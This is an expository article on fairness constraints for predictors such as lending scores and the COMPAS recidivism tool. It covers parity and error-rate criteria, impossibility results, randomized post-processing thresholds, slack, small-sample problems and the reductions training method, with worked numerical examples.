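# Fairness and safety constraints on predictors: imposing them during training or on the outputs

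## What is constrained, and at which stage

A predictor is a rule that maps information about a case to a score or a decision. Banks use predictors to decide on loans, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Engineers usually train a predictor to be accurate on average, but Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that good average accuracy is compatible with systematic discrimination against some groups. A fairness constraint is a condition meant to rule this out, for instance that creditworthy applicants get loans at the same rate whatever their sex. Makers of language models impose related constraints when they want a model to avoid certain outputs. In both settings, the makers can build the constraint into training, or train without it and apply it to the outputs.

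### A lender's score

Suppose a lender must decide which loan applications to accept. The lender knows some features of each applicant, such as income and past debts, but does not know the outcome, which is whether the applicant would repay. The predictor turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores when repayment is more likely, and the lender accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold.

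A lender can err by lending to someone who defaults (a false positive) or by refusing someone who would have repaid (a false negative). The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom it accepts. A loss function assigns a penalty to each error, and training searches for the predictor with the lowest average loss on past cases. A predictor trained only to minimize this loss is called unconstrained.

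The loss also determines the threshold. If both errors cost the same, the lender should accept anyone more likely than not to repay, so the threshold is 1/2. If a default costs six times what a good loan earns, as in the example in the textbook chapter *Classification* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. Lowering the threshold admits more good borrowers and more bad ones. The ROC curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A more informative score has a higher curve.

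A score is calibrated if applicants repay at the rate it predicts, so that 80% of those with a score of 0.8 repay. The Bayes-optimal score is the true probability of repayment given all the features the predictor may use. It is the best score those features allow, but it is still the same for two applicants with identical features, even if only one of them repays. Lenders can only approximate it through training, because most combinations of features occur rarely or never in their records.

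### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two groups, A and B, and that the predictor gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. The threshold is 1/2. The table also shows what the refused applicants would have done, which a real lender would not find out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, accepted, repays | 400 | 160 |
| Score 0.8, accepted, defaults | 100 | 40 |
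| Score 0.2, refused, would have repaid | 100 | 160 |
| Score 0.2, refused, would have defaulted | 400 | 640 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Here D = 1 means acceptance, Y = 1 means repayment, and G is the group attribute, the characteristic across which the constraint compares people.

Demographic parity requires the same share of acceptances in each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

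Here the shares are 500 in 1,000 and 200 in 1,000, or 50% against 20%.

Equal opportunity looks only at those who would repay, and requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The lender accepts 400 of 500 good borrowers in group A (80%) and 160 of 320 in group B (50%).

Equalized odds adds the same demand for those who would default:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

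The false positive rates are 100 in 500, or 20%, and 40 in 680, or about 6%, so the lender's decisions meet none of the three conditions. A relaxed version of each condition allows some difference between groups, but most people would consider a gap of 30 percentage points too large.

Demographic parity is the easiest of the three to work with mathematically, but it has well-known faults. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) showed that decisions can satisfy it and still be blatantly unfair to individuals. A lender could choose borrowers carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, accept equal shares of both, and leave group B with a worse repayment record for the next round. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. A lender who foresaw every outcome would accept 50% of group A and 32% of group B, which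 violates parity.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds and tested them on FICO credit scores. A perfect predictor always satisfies both criteria. However, both measure errors against an outcome that may itself reflect past unfairness. If members of group B default more often because earlier lenders gave them worse terms, equalizing error rates does not remove the effect of those terms on who "would repay".

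### Why leaving out the group attribute does not help

Deleting the group attribute from the data rarely prevents a predictor from using it, because other features encode it. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One such feature reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but the hundreds in a browsing history can together predict it.

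A predictor trained without the group attribute can reconstruct it from many weakly related features wherever that lowers the loss, and often ends up as nearly the same function as one trained with it. For example, suppose two groups are equally large, and the features are independent and normally distributed in both, with means only a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best guess of someone's group is right 54% of the time using one feature, 84% using 100, and about 98% using 400.

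Deleting sensitive features can also do harm. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) used lending data to compare deletion with a method that keeps those features and constrains the result. The constrained method earned the lender more profit and gave creditworthy applicants a better chance of a loan. Applying a constraint generally requires more knowledge of who belongs to which group, at least during development of the predictor.

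### Calibration against equal error rates

The lender's score in the table is perfectly calibrated in both groups. In each group, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay, and 20% of those with a score of 0.2 do. The error rates still differ widely between the groups because their base rates, the shares who would repay, are 50% in A and 32% in B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three fairness conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that repayers have the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters have the same average score in both groups. The last two apply the idea of equal error rates to scores rather than decisions.

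The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, s the average score of its repayers and t the average score of its defaulters. Calibration forces the average score of the whole group to equal p, so

p·s + (1 − p)·t = p, and therefore t / (1 − s) = p / (1 − p).

If s and t are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so p must be the same too, unless s = 1 and t = 0, which is perfect prediction. In the table, repayers' scores average 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B, while defaulters' scores average 0.32 and about 0.24. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score that nearly meets all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

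For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached the parallel result through an identity. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of accepted applicants who repay, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

In the table, PPV is 80% in both groups. If PPV stays at 80% and group B's true positive rate rises to group A's 80%, the identity gives group B a false positive rate of 9.4%, against 20% in group A. If both of group B's error rates are instead made to match group A's, group B would have 256 accepted repayers and 136 accepted defaulters, and its PPV would drop to 65%. A loan officer would then have a reason to treat an acceptance in group B as worth less.

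The dispute that prompted this work was over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with whether defendants reoffended over the next two years. The "positive" outcome here is reoffending, so a false positive harms the defendant. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend had a medium or high score, against 23% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

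Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same for both races, and other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were roughly calibrated. ProPublica's own counts support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended. Both sides' calculations were correct, but because recorded reoffending was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool that satisfied Northpointe's criterion could not also have satisfied ProPublica's.

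A processing error in ProPublica's data inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36% to 45%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), but barely changed the disputed false positive and false negative rates. If a high-risk label added a year in jail, Chouldechova's formula implies that the difference in false positive rates would make black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

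The impossibility applies only when the same output has to be both calibrated and equal in its error rates. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar require calibration of the score and equal error rates for the decisions based on it, and show that both are possible if the features are informative enough. For example, suppose the lender in the table accepts 50% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. Then 71% of accepted applicants repay in A and 54% in B, while 38% of refused applicants in A and 23% in B would repay. If these four percentages are used as the scores, the scores are calibrated, a single threshold of 1/2 reproduces the decisions, and the error rates are equal. But 150 good borrowers in group A who had loans before now have none, and accepted applicants still have different chances of repaying in the two groups.

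Base rates can also change, although the theorems treat them as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who change their behavior in response to the consequences of a decision. An institution that can adjust fines or rewards can then equalize the base rates, which removes the conflict. But the same decision may have to carry different consequences for different groups, which many would consider unfair in itself.

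The Bayes-optimal score is calibrated in every group that the features reveal, so ordinary training, which approximates that score, tends to produce calibration without an explicit constraint. *Classification* illustrates this with a standard model that predicts income from US census data and gives scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Ordinary training does not equalize error rates in the same way, so a lender who takes repayment rates as given and wants equal error rates has to impose them and choose at which stage to do so.

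### Data, training or outputs

Pre-processing changes the data before training. The lender might give more weight to the records of group B's good borrowers, or relabel some past cases. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a popular method called "massaging", which ranks the cases and changes the labels of those close to the line between acceptance and refusal.

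In-processing changes the training. The lender might add to the loss a penalty that grows with the gap between the groups' true positive rates, so that training trades accuracy against the gap. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) also lists adversarial methods, which train a second model to predict the group and train the predictor to make those predictions fail.

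Post-processing changes how the lender uses a trained predictor's scores without changing the predictor itself. The simplest form is a separate threshold for each group. Post-processing works on any predictor, even one the lender bought and cannot inspect. However, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* that it typically requires the group attribute when the decision is made, whereas in-processing methods can limit its use to training.

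Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 212 use in-processing, 123 use pre-processing and 56 use post-processing, with some counted more than once. The boundaries between these stages are not always clear; the textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, for example, places resampling the data somewhere between pre-processing and constrained training. The distinction between constraining a predictor during training and correcting its outputs afterward is clearer and matters most.

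A predictor trained under the constraint can use its limited capacity for the distinctions that matter under that constraint, and according to *Classification* this can lead to the highest utility. But Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is already Bayes-optimal, adjusting it afterwards gives the best decisions any predictor could reach under equalized odds, so training under the constraint adds nothing. Real scores fall short of Bayes optimality by amounts that vary from case to case. Training under the constraint may also leave the predictor with less information about the applicants, which no later choice of threshold can restore.

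## Adjusting a trained predictor's outputs to equalize error rates

Hardt and colleagues published the standard post-processing procedure in the same paper that defined equalized odds and equal opportunity. The procedure can override some of the predictor's outputs at random. Researchers still build on it. Penn and Patty, for example, equalize error rates with randomized post-processing, then ask what changing the consequences of a decision can add.

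### Starting from yes-or-no predictions

Suppose a trained predictor outputs only yes or no. Hardt and colleagues call a new predictor "derived" if it uses only this output and the person's group, possibly with added randomness. With two groups, there are four combinations of group and output, so any derived predictor can be described by four numbers, the probabilities of a yes for each combination.

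To choose these four probabilities, the decision maker needs to estimate each group's true and false positive rates from past cases with known outcomes.

Let f be a group's original false positive rate and t its original true positive rate. If the decision maker accepts a random share p of the group's predicted positives and a random share q of its predicted negatives, the new rates are

new false positive rate = f·p + (1 − f)·q

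new true positive rate = t·p + (1 − t)·q

As p and q range from 0 to 1, these new rates fill a parallelogram on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Its corners are (0, 0), where the decision maker refuses everyone; (f, t), where they follow the predictor; (1 − f, 1 − t), where they do the opposite; and (1, 1), where they accept everyone. Hardt and colleagues prove that derived predictors can reach exactly the points in this region.

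For example, take two groups of 1,000 loan applicants. In each group, 500 would repay and 500 would default. The predictor has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8 in group 0, and rates of 0.3 and 0.6 in group 1. A lender who follows it makes 200 errors in group 0 and 350 in group 1, an overall error rate of 27.5%.

Equalized odds requires the same pair of rates in both groups, so the pair has to lie in both parallelograms. Here the parallelogram of group 1 lies entirely inside that of group 0, because the predictor is better for group 0 throughout. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best pair is the one where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the most. Within the smaller parallelogram that is the corner (0.3, 0.6), so the lender keeps following the predictor in group 1 and has to move group 0 to the same point. The shares p and q for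 group 0 must satisfy

0.2p + 0.8q = 0.3

0.8p + 0.2q = 0.6

which gives p = 0.7 and q = 0.2. The lender accepts 70% of group 0's predicted positives and 20% of its predicted negatives, choosing at random in both cases. Group 0's accepted applicants then include 280 + 20 = 300 of its 500 good borrowers and 70 + 80 = 150 of its 500 bad ones. Both groups now have 350 errors, and the overall error rate is 35%.

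Equal opportunity increases the error rate less because only the true positive rates must match. The lender can lower group 0's true positive rate to 60% by accepting 75% of its predicted positives and none of its predicted negatives, which also lowers its false positive rate to 15%. The overall error rate is then 31.25%. In this example, the lender could get the same error rate by instead raising group 1's true positive rate to 80%, accepting all of its predicted positives and half of its predicted negatives.

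| Rule | Group 0: false, true positive rate | Group 1: false, true positive rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20%, 80% | 30%, 60% | 27.5% |
| Equal opportunity, lowering group 0 | 15%, 60% | 30%, 60% | 31.25% |
| Equal opportunity, raising group 1 | 20%, 80% | 65%, 80% | 31.25% |
| Equalized odds | 30%, 60% | 30%, 60% | 35% |

In general, the four probabilities can be found by solving a linear program, which minimizes a linear function under linear constraints and which standard software solves quickly. The function is the expected cost of errors, and the constraints are that each probability lies between 0 and 1 and that the required rates match. A solution always exists because refusing everyone gives both groups the same rates. Sometimes refusing everyone is also the best solution. If a false positive cost three times as much as a false negative in this example,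 the lender would minimize its costs under either criterion by refusing all 2,000 applicants, even though following the predictor in group 0 would still be worthwhile without the constraint.

### Making the better-served group worse off

In this example, equalized odds leaves the lender's decisions about group 1 unchanged, while in group 0, 100 fewer good borrowers and 50 more bad ones get loans. Meeting an equality constraint by making the better-served group worse off, with no gain to the other, is called levelling down. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects to it in terms of the two groups' preferences. Here, members of the worse-served group have no reason to care which rule the lender uses, and members of the other group strongly prefer the original one.

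Equalized odds does not always have this effect. In the earlier lending example, the predictor's false and true positive rates were 20% and 80% in group A and about 6% and 50% in group B. Neither group's parallelogram contains the other, and the best common point is where their edges cross, at a false positive rate of about 13.5% and a true positive rate of about 54%. To reach it, the lender accepts 68% of high-scoring applicants in group A, and all high-scoring applicants plus 8% of low-scoring ones in group B. Group B gains something, but far less than group A loses. In group B, 13 more good borrowers get loans, but so do 52 more who will default. In group A, 130 fewer good borrowers and 32 fewer bad ones get loans. The overall error rate rises from 20% to 26.8%.

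Under equal opportunity, a small difference in costs can determine whether the lender levels down. The two solutions in the table above tie only because both errors cost the same. If refusing a good borrower cost slightly more than accepting a bad one, raising group 1 would be the better solution, and if it cost slightly less, lowering group 0 would be. Neither criterion includes a preference between these outcomes, so a decision maker who has one has to add it to the program.

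Hardt and colleagues defend their criteria by pointing to incentives. The constraint shifts the burden of poor prediction from the group whose outcomes are predicted badly, which can do nothing about it, to the decision maker, who can invest in better prediction. To see how strong this incentive is in the worked example, suppose the lender could collect better data on group 1 and predict its outcomes as well as those of group 0. The overall error rate would fall from 27.5% to 20% without a constraint, a gain of 7.5 points, and from 35% to 20% under equalized odds, a gain of 15 points. If group 1 were only a tenth of all applicants, the gain would be just 1.5 points without the constraint, but still 15 points with it.

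This is a good argument when the decision maker can get better data and loses enough from errors to want it. Until the predictor improves, though, the good borrowers in group 0 who no longer get loans are harmed too. Hardt and colleagues advise using their procedure only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. In that situation the incentive cannot improve anything, and the objection about levelling down still applies.

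### Scores, thresholds and lotteries

Most predictors produce a score, which contains more information than a yes or no, so adjusting the score can satisfy the constraint with less loss of accuracy. A lender who sets a different threshold for each group chooses one point on each group's ROC curve.

A separate threshold for each group is enough to achieve equal opportunity. The lender picks a target true positive rate and finds the threshold in each group that achieves it. Hardt and colleagues show that the lowest achievable expected loss is a convex function of the target, so a simple numerical search finds the best target. No randomness is needed as long as the ROC curves are continuous. If many people share the same score, as they do when the predictor outputs only yes or no, the lender may have to accept some of them at random to hit the target exactly.

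Equalized odds is harder because the groups must be at the same point on the graph, and their ROC curves may meet only at the two ends, where the lender accepts everyone or no one. The lender can solve this by using two thresholds for a group, accepting everyone above the upper one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and accepting those in between with a fixed probability. The resulting rates lie on the straight line between two points of the ROC curve, so with the right thresholds and probability the lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. All groups can reach the points on or under every group's curve. The best of these lie on whichever curve is lowest at each false positive rate, so the lender must lower the true positive rate of any group whose curve is higher there.

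Randomness is unnecessary when all groups have the same ROC curve but reach the same point on it at different thresholds. Otherwise, according to *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024), exact group fairness generally requires some randomness for a predictor with more than trivial accuracy. Some in-processing methods also use randomness, returning a random mixture of several predictors.

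Many people dislike the idea of deciding loans or bail by lottery. Two applicants with identical features can get different decisions, which may seem unfair to the one who loses. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* adds that chance determines who gets the worse decisions, so they are not necessarily the people whose outcomes were hardest to predict.

*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes how applicants could defeat the lottery. Someone whose score falls between the two thresholds could ask the bank to run the model again until it approves the loan. If each run has a 50% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of five runs approves the loan is 97%. In effect the lower threshold becomes the only one, so the decisions generally no longer satisfy equalized odds. A bank could prevent this by drawing once for each applicant and keeping the result.

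Another objection is that a person's chance of acceptance changes suddenly at each threshold. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) argues that small changes in a person's score, which can come from imprecise instruments or human error, should never dramatically change their odds of acceptance. With a fixed probability between two thresholds, the odds jump twice. An ordinary single threshold is worse in this respect, because the chance of acceptance jumps from 0 to 1. The objection is therefore a reason to let the probability rise gradually with the score, not to return to a single threshold.

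Users of post-processing software may not realize that it makes some decisions at random. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, the open-source Fairlearn library's implementation of the procedure, and found that its results differed between otherwise identical runs. Narla's code had not set the optimizer's random seed, which is separate from the predictors' seeds. An auditor who reruns such a system without fixing that seed could record different decisions for the same people.

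### Allowing some slack

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, show how to find the best decisions when the gaps may be as large as some slack r. Instead of looking for one point that all groups share, their method gives each group its own point. For every pair of groups a and b, the points must satisfy

|FPR(a) − FPR(b)| ≤ r and |TPR(a) − TPR(b)| ≤ r

Each group's point must also lie within the region reachable from that group's ROC curve. The overall loss is a weighted sum of the groups' error rates, with weights that depend on the number of actual positives and negatives in each group. The constraints and the loss are linear, so the problem is again a linear program. Popular software packages lacked an efficient way to solve the relaxed version, so Cruz and Hardt released their own package, error-parity.

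In the worked example, allowing some slack helps considerably. The table shows the best solution for several values of r, with Group 1 at (0.3, 0.6) in every row.

| Slack | Group 0: false, true positive rate | Predicted positives accepted in group 0 | Predicted negatives accepted in group 0 | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30%, 60% | 70% | 20% | 35% |
| 5 points | 25%, 65% | 78% | 12% | 32.5% |
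| 10 points | 20%, 70% | 87% | 3% | 30% |
| 20 points | 20%, 80% | 100% | 0% | 27.5% |

Each additional point of slack, up to 12, lowers the overall error rate by half a point. The lottery also shrinks as the slack grows, and at 20 points it disappears and the constraint has no effect. With real-valued scores, randomness can become unnecessary at a much smaller slack. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which exact equalized odds requires randomness but a slack of 5 points does not, because the slack lets every group be on the edge of its own reachable region.

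Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, set a separate limit for each kind of error on how much its rate may differ between groups. This is useful when one kind of error is more harmful than the other, as when a court considers it worse to detain people who would not reoffend than to release people who would.

### What the criteria cost a lender in the FICO data

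Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850, and the borrowers are grouped as Asian, black, Hispanic or white non-Hispanic. A borrower counts as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account during the following 18 to 24 months.

The lender in this case study breaks even on borrowers who have an 82% chance of not defaulting, so a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6 times, as much as a missed good one. That break-even rate corresponds to a credit score cutoff of 620, which was common for prime-rate loans. Hardt and colleagues calculated the highest profit under each rule as a share of what the lender could earn by setting the most profitable threshold for each group.

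| Rule | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race blind | Same threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Same acceptance rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Same acceptance rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Same acceptance rate overall | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs the lender almost nothing but does little for fairness, because Black borrowers who would not default are still much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian ones. Demographic parity reverses this pattern but costs the lender 30% of its profit. Equal opportunity costs less than a quarter as much.

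The large gap between equal opportunity and equalized odds arises because the scores predict default more accurately for white borrowers than for other groups. Under equal opportunity, the lender can use that accuracy to turn away more of the white borrowers who would default. Equalized odds forbids this because white defaulters would then be less likely to get loans than defaulters from other groups. The lender's decisions about every group can therefore be only as accurate as its decisions about the group that is hardest to predict. The lender also becomes more cautious, which makes it slightly harder for non-defaulters in all groups to get a loan.

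The ranking of the criteria is probably more informative than the exact percentages. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome because its higher rate makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see. At the 620 cutoff, 18% of borrowers default on some account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%. The calculation covers only the lender's profit, not what happens to borrowers after they get a loan, which other researchers later simulated with the same data.

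### Several constraints and many classes

The original procedure enforces one criterion on a yes-or-no decision. Recent post-processing methods can enforce several criteria at once, or handle decisions with more than two options.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, combine demographic parity and equalized odds with predictive parity, meaning equal positive predictive values across groups. These criteria conflict when base rates differ, so the method allows some slack in each. Positive predictive value, the share of accepted people who are actual positives, is a ratio of a group's rates, so predictive parity is not a linear constraint on those rates. Jiang and Dobriban make it linear by requiring every group's value to be close to a fixed target, such as 70%. Their algorithm solves a linear program for each target on a grid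 and keeps the best solution, then looks for decision rules that achieve the chosen rates with as few random changes as possible.

Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on the COMPAS data and on ACSIncome, a dataset for predicting income from US census surveys, allowing a gap of up to 5 points on every constraint. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on ACSIncome. Both results were within a point of the best possible under those constraints, which they calculated using the test data. The average gaps stayed at or below 5 points, except for predictive parity, where they were 7 points. The randomization changed only 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. Accuracy could fall by more than this because these percentages don't include decisions changed when the method adjusted the thresholds earlier.

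A comparison method that targeted only equalized odds kept accuracy at 67% and 78%, so most of the loss came from adding the other constraints. Those constraints also widened the gap between groups in the share of refused people who are actual positives, from 3 points to 15 on COMPAS. When Jiang and Dobriban constrained this gap too on ACSIncome, along with equal opportunity and predictive parity and with a slack of 10 points, accuracy dropped to 57%. The difference in false positive rates, which they had left unconstrained, rose from 9 points to 57. Satisfying more criteria therefore does not guarantee a fairer result overall.

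For decisions with many possible classes, such as sorting people into several income brackets, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, derive a rule that corrects the probability of each class and then picks the class with the highest corrected value. For demographic parity, the corrected value of class i for a person with features x is

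P(class i | x) + Σ λ(i, a) · (1 − P(group a | x) / P(group a))

where the sum runs over all groups a. The numbers λ(i, a) are like prices, which an algorithm sets so that the constraint holds at the lowest cost in accuracy. If too few members of group a are in class i, for example, a negative λ(i, a) raises the value of that class for anyone whose features make membership in group a more likely than average.

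This rule does not need the group attribute when the decision is made, because an additional model estimates the person's group from their features. The rule can also be nearly deterministic. Zhang and colleagues first smooth it, so that it gives every class some probability, because this makes the constraint weights easier to compute. With little smoothing, one class gets almost all the probability in most cases. A user who needs a fixed answer can always choose the most likely class, though this may reduce accuracy or mildly violate the constraint.

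Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, use the same kind of smoothing and constraint weights for a broader set of requirements. Besides fairness, these include limits on how often a predictor may abstain and how often it may disagree with the version it replaces. For instance, a company could require demographic parity while sending at most 5% of cases to a human. Once the company has estimates of the losses and constraints, the algorithm can set the weights using only unlabelled cases, which can arrive one at a time. Chzhen and colleagues prove bounds on how far the resulting decisions can violate the constraints, but the bounds depend on how accurate those estimates are.

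### When the measured error rates are unreliable

All of these methods require estimates of each group's error rates. Hardt and colleagues assumed that decision makers can estimate these rates very precisely, and explicitly ignored sampling error. Later work has found problems with both the recorded outcomes and the number of cases.

The recorded outcomes may be misleading because past decisions affected them. Mishler and colleagues give the example of a school district that wants to predict which students will fail without a tutor. If a student needed a tutor, got one, and passed, the records show only that the student passed. In their simulation, 60% of the minority students who needed a tutor had received one, compared with 40% of the majority students. If tutoring saves half of the students who would otherwise fail, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded outcomes would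 identify 66% of the majority students who need a tutor and 59% of the minority students who do. With more effective tutoring, the gap is larger, and minority students are less likely to get the help they need than before the predictor existed. Mishler and colleagues therefore estimate what would have happened without the intervention and equalize error rates for that outcome.

Small groups are a more common problem. A true positive rate depends only on a group's actual positives, who may be very few. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) calculates that estimating such a rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 184 cases. By the same formula, estimating it to within 5 points takes 738. In a group where 32% of applicants repay, a lender would need records of about 2,300 applicants to have 738 who repaid.

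Audits often rely on much less. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares true positive rates by race in medical data, and two of the groups have only 43 and 31 hospital readmissions. An estimated true positive rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 17 points with 31 independent cases, but these 31 readmissions came from just 24 patients. The paper also tests whether gaps stay within 5 points when identical models are rerun with different numerical settings. Sampling error alone left 17 of the 60 verdicts uncertain. Six of those 17 changed under some setting, and none of the other 43 did. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap confidence intervals, a common way to measure sampling uncertainty, are unreliable for extremely small groups.

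Under equalized odds, errors of this kind affect every group, because the group with the lowest estimated curve limits the rates that all the others can have. If the lender in the worked example had measured group 1's true positive rate on 31 people, it could not tell whether to lower group 0's rate to 60%, to 45%, or hardly at all.

In Narla's tests of ThresholdOptimizer, small groups distorted the evaluation. The initial gap in acceptance rates was above 20 percentage points in 14 combinations of model and dataset, and imposing demographic parity appeared to narrow it in only 9 of them. Four of the five failures were due to tiny groups. The COMPAS test data, for example, include seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The software measures the gap between the most and least favored groups regardless of their size. For one model, the largest difference in error rates was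 100 points with these eight people and 29.6 points without them. When Narla left out all groups with fewer than 30 records, the constraint narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations.

The one remaining failure had a different cause. Narla had chosen the thresholds using the same records the predictor was trained on, as the examples in Fairlearn's documentation do. The predictor was a random forest, which fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on those records poorly predicted its scores on new ones. In data on students' grades, the gap between the sexes widened from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the thresholds on records the predictor had not seen, the gap shrank to 0.7 points.

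Choosing thresholds on separate records is easy if there are enough records, but it leaves even fewer cases for estimating the error rates of small groups. Excluding those groups makes the measured gap more stable, but then no one checks how the predictor treats their members.

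## Training a predictor under a fairness constraint

Most training algorithms lower the loss gradually by making many small changes to a predictor. A constraint on the gap in acceptance rates between groups is hard to impose this way, because a small change in an applicant's score usually doesn't change the decision. The gap stays constant until someone crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. In-processing methods either turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems or replace the gap with a smooth quantity that training can reduce gradually.

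### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for training a predictor under a fairness constraint. The method works with any training algorithm that accepts a different weight for each case, such as logistic regression or boosted trees, and the algorithm itself does not have to handle the constraint. The method can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, either exactly or within a chosen tolerance. It cannot enforce calibration or equal positive predictive values, because these are conditions on the people who receive a given output, and which people receive it depends on the predictor.

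For demographic parity, the problem is to minimize the error rate err(Q) subject to

|P(D = 1 | G = a) − P(D = 1)| ≤ ε, for every group a

Q is a randomized classifier, meaning a set of ordinary classifiers, each with a probability. The constraint compares each group with the whole population, not with the other groups. If there are two groups of equal size, each group's rate differs from the overall rate by half the gap between the two rates, so a slack of 5 percentage points allows a gap of 10.

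Agarwal and colleagues then write the constraints into the objective. Each group has two inequalities, one for an acceptance rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. Each inequality k gets a multiplier λ(k) of zero or more, which acts as a price on violating it. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ(k) · (violation(k) − ε)

The solution is the equilibrium of a game. A learner chooses Q to make L small, and an opponent chooses the multipliers, whose sum may not exceed a bound B, to make L large. Whenever Q violates a constraint by more than the slack, the opponent can raise L by shifting weight to that constraint. A computer plays both sides in rounds:

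1. The opponent computes each multiplier from a running total θ(k), using λ(k) = B · exp(θ(k)) / (1 + Σ exp(θ(j))).
2. The learner trains the classifier that minimizes L at these multipliers.
3. The opponent adds a step size η times the excess violation, violation(k) − ε, to each θ(k).
4. The game ends when neither side could gain more than a small tolerance ν by departing from its average play.

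All the totals start at zero, so in the first round the multipliers on "too high" and "too low" cancel, and the learner trains the unconstrained predictor. Software libraries list the method as "exponentiated gradient", after its update rule.

### One round with two groups

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and the lender has been accepting too many people in A relative to B. In the current round there is a multiplier of 0.1 on the constraint that A's acceptance rate may not exceed the overall rate, and another of 0.1 on the constraint that B's may not fall below it. In net terms λ(A) = 0.1 and λ(B) = −0.1. If p(a) is group a's share of the population, the cost of accepting one of its members changes by

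λ(a) / p(a) − (λ(A) + λ(B))

This comes to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 in group A and −0.2 in group B. The cost of refusing someone stays the same. Each training case's weight is the difference between the two costs, and its label is the decision with the lower cost.

| Applicant | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Label for this round | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repays | 0.2 | 1 | Accept | 0.8 |
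| Group A, defaults | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Group B, repays | −0.2 | 1 | Accept | 1.2 |
| Group B, defaults | 0.8 | 0 | Refuse | 0.8 |

At these multipliers the labels still match the true outcomes, so the round only reweights the data. With multipliers above 0.5, accepting a good borrower in group A would incur a larger penalty than refusing one, and the learner would train on data in which A's good borrowers are labeled "refuse".

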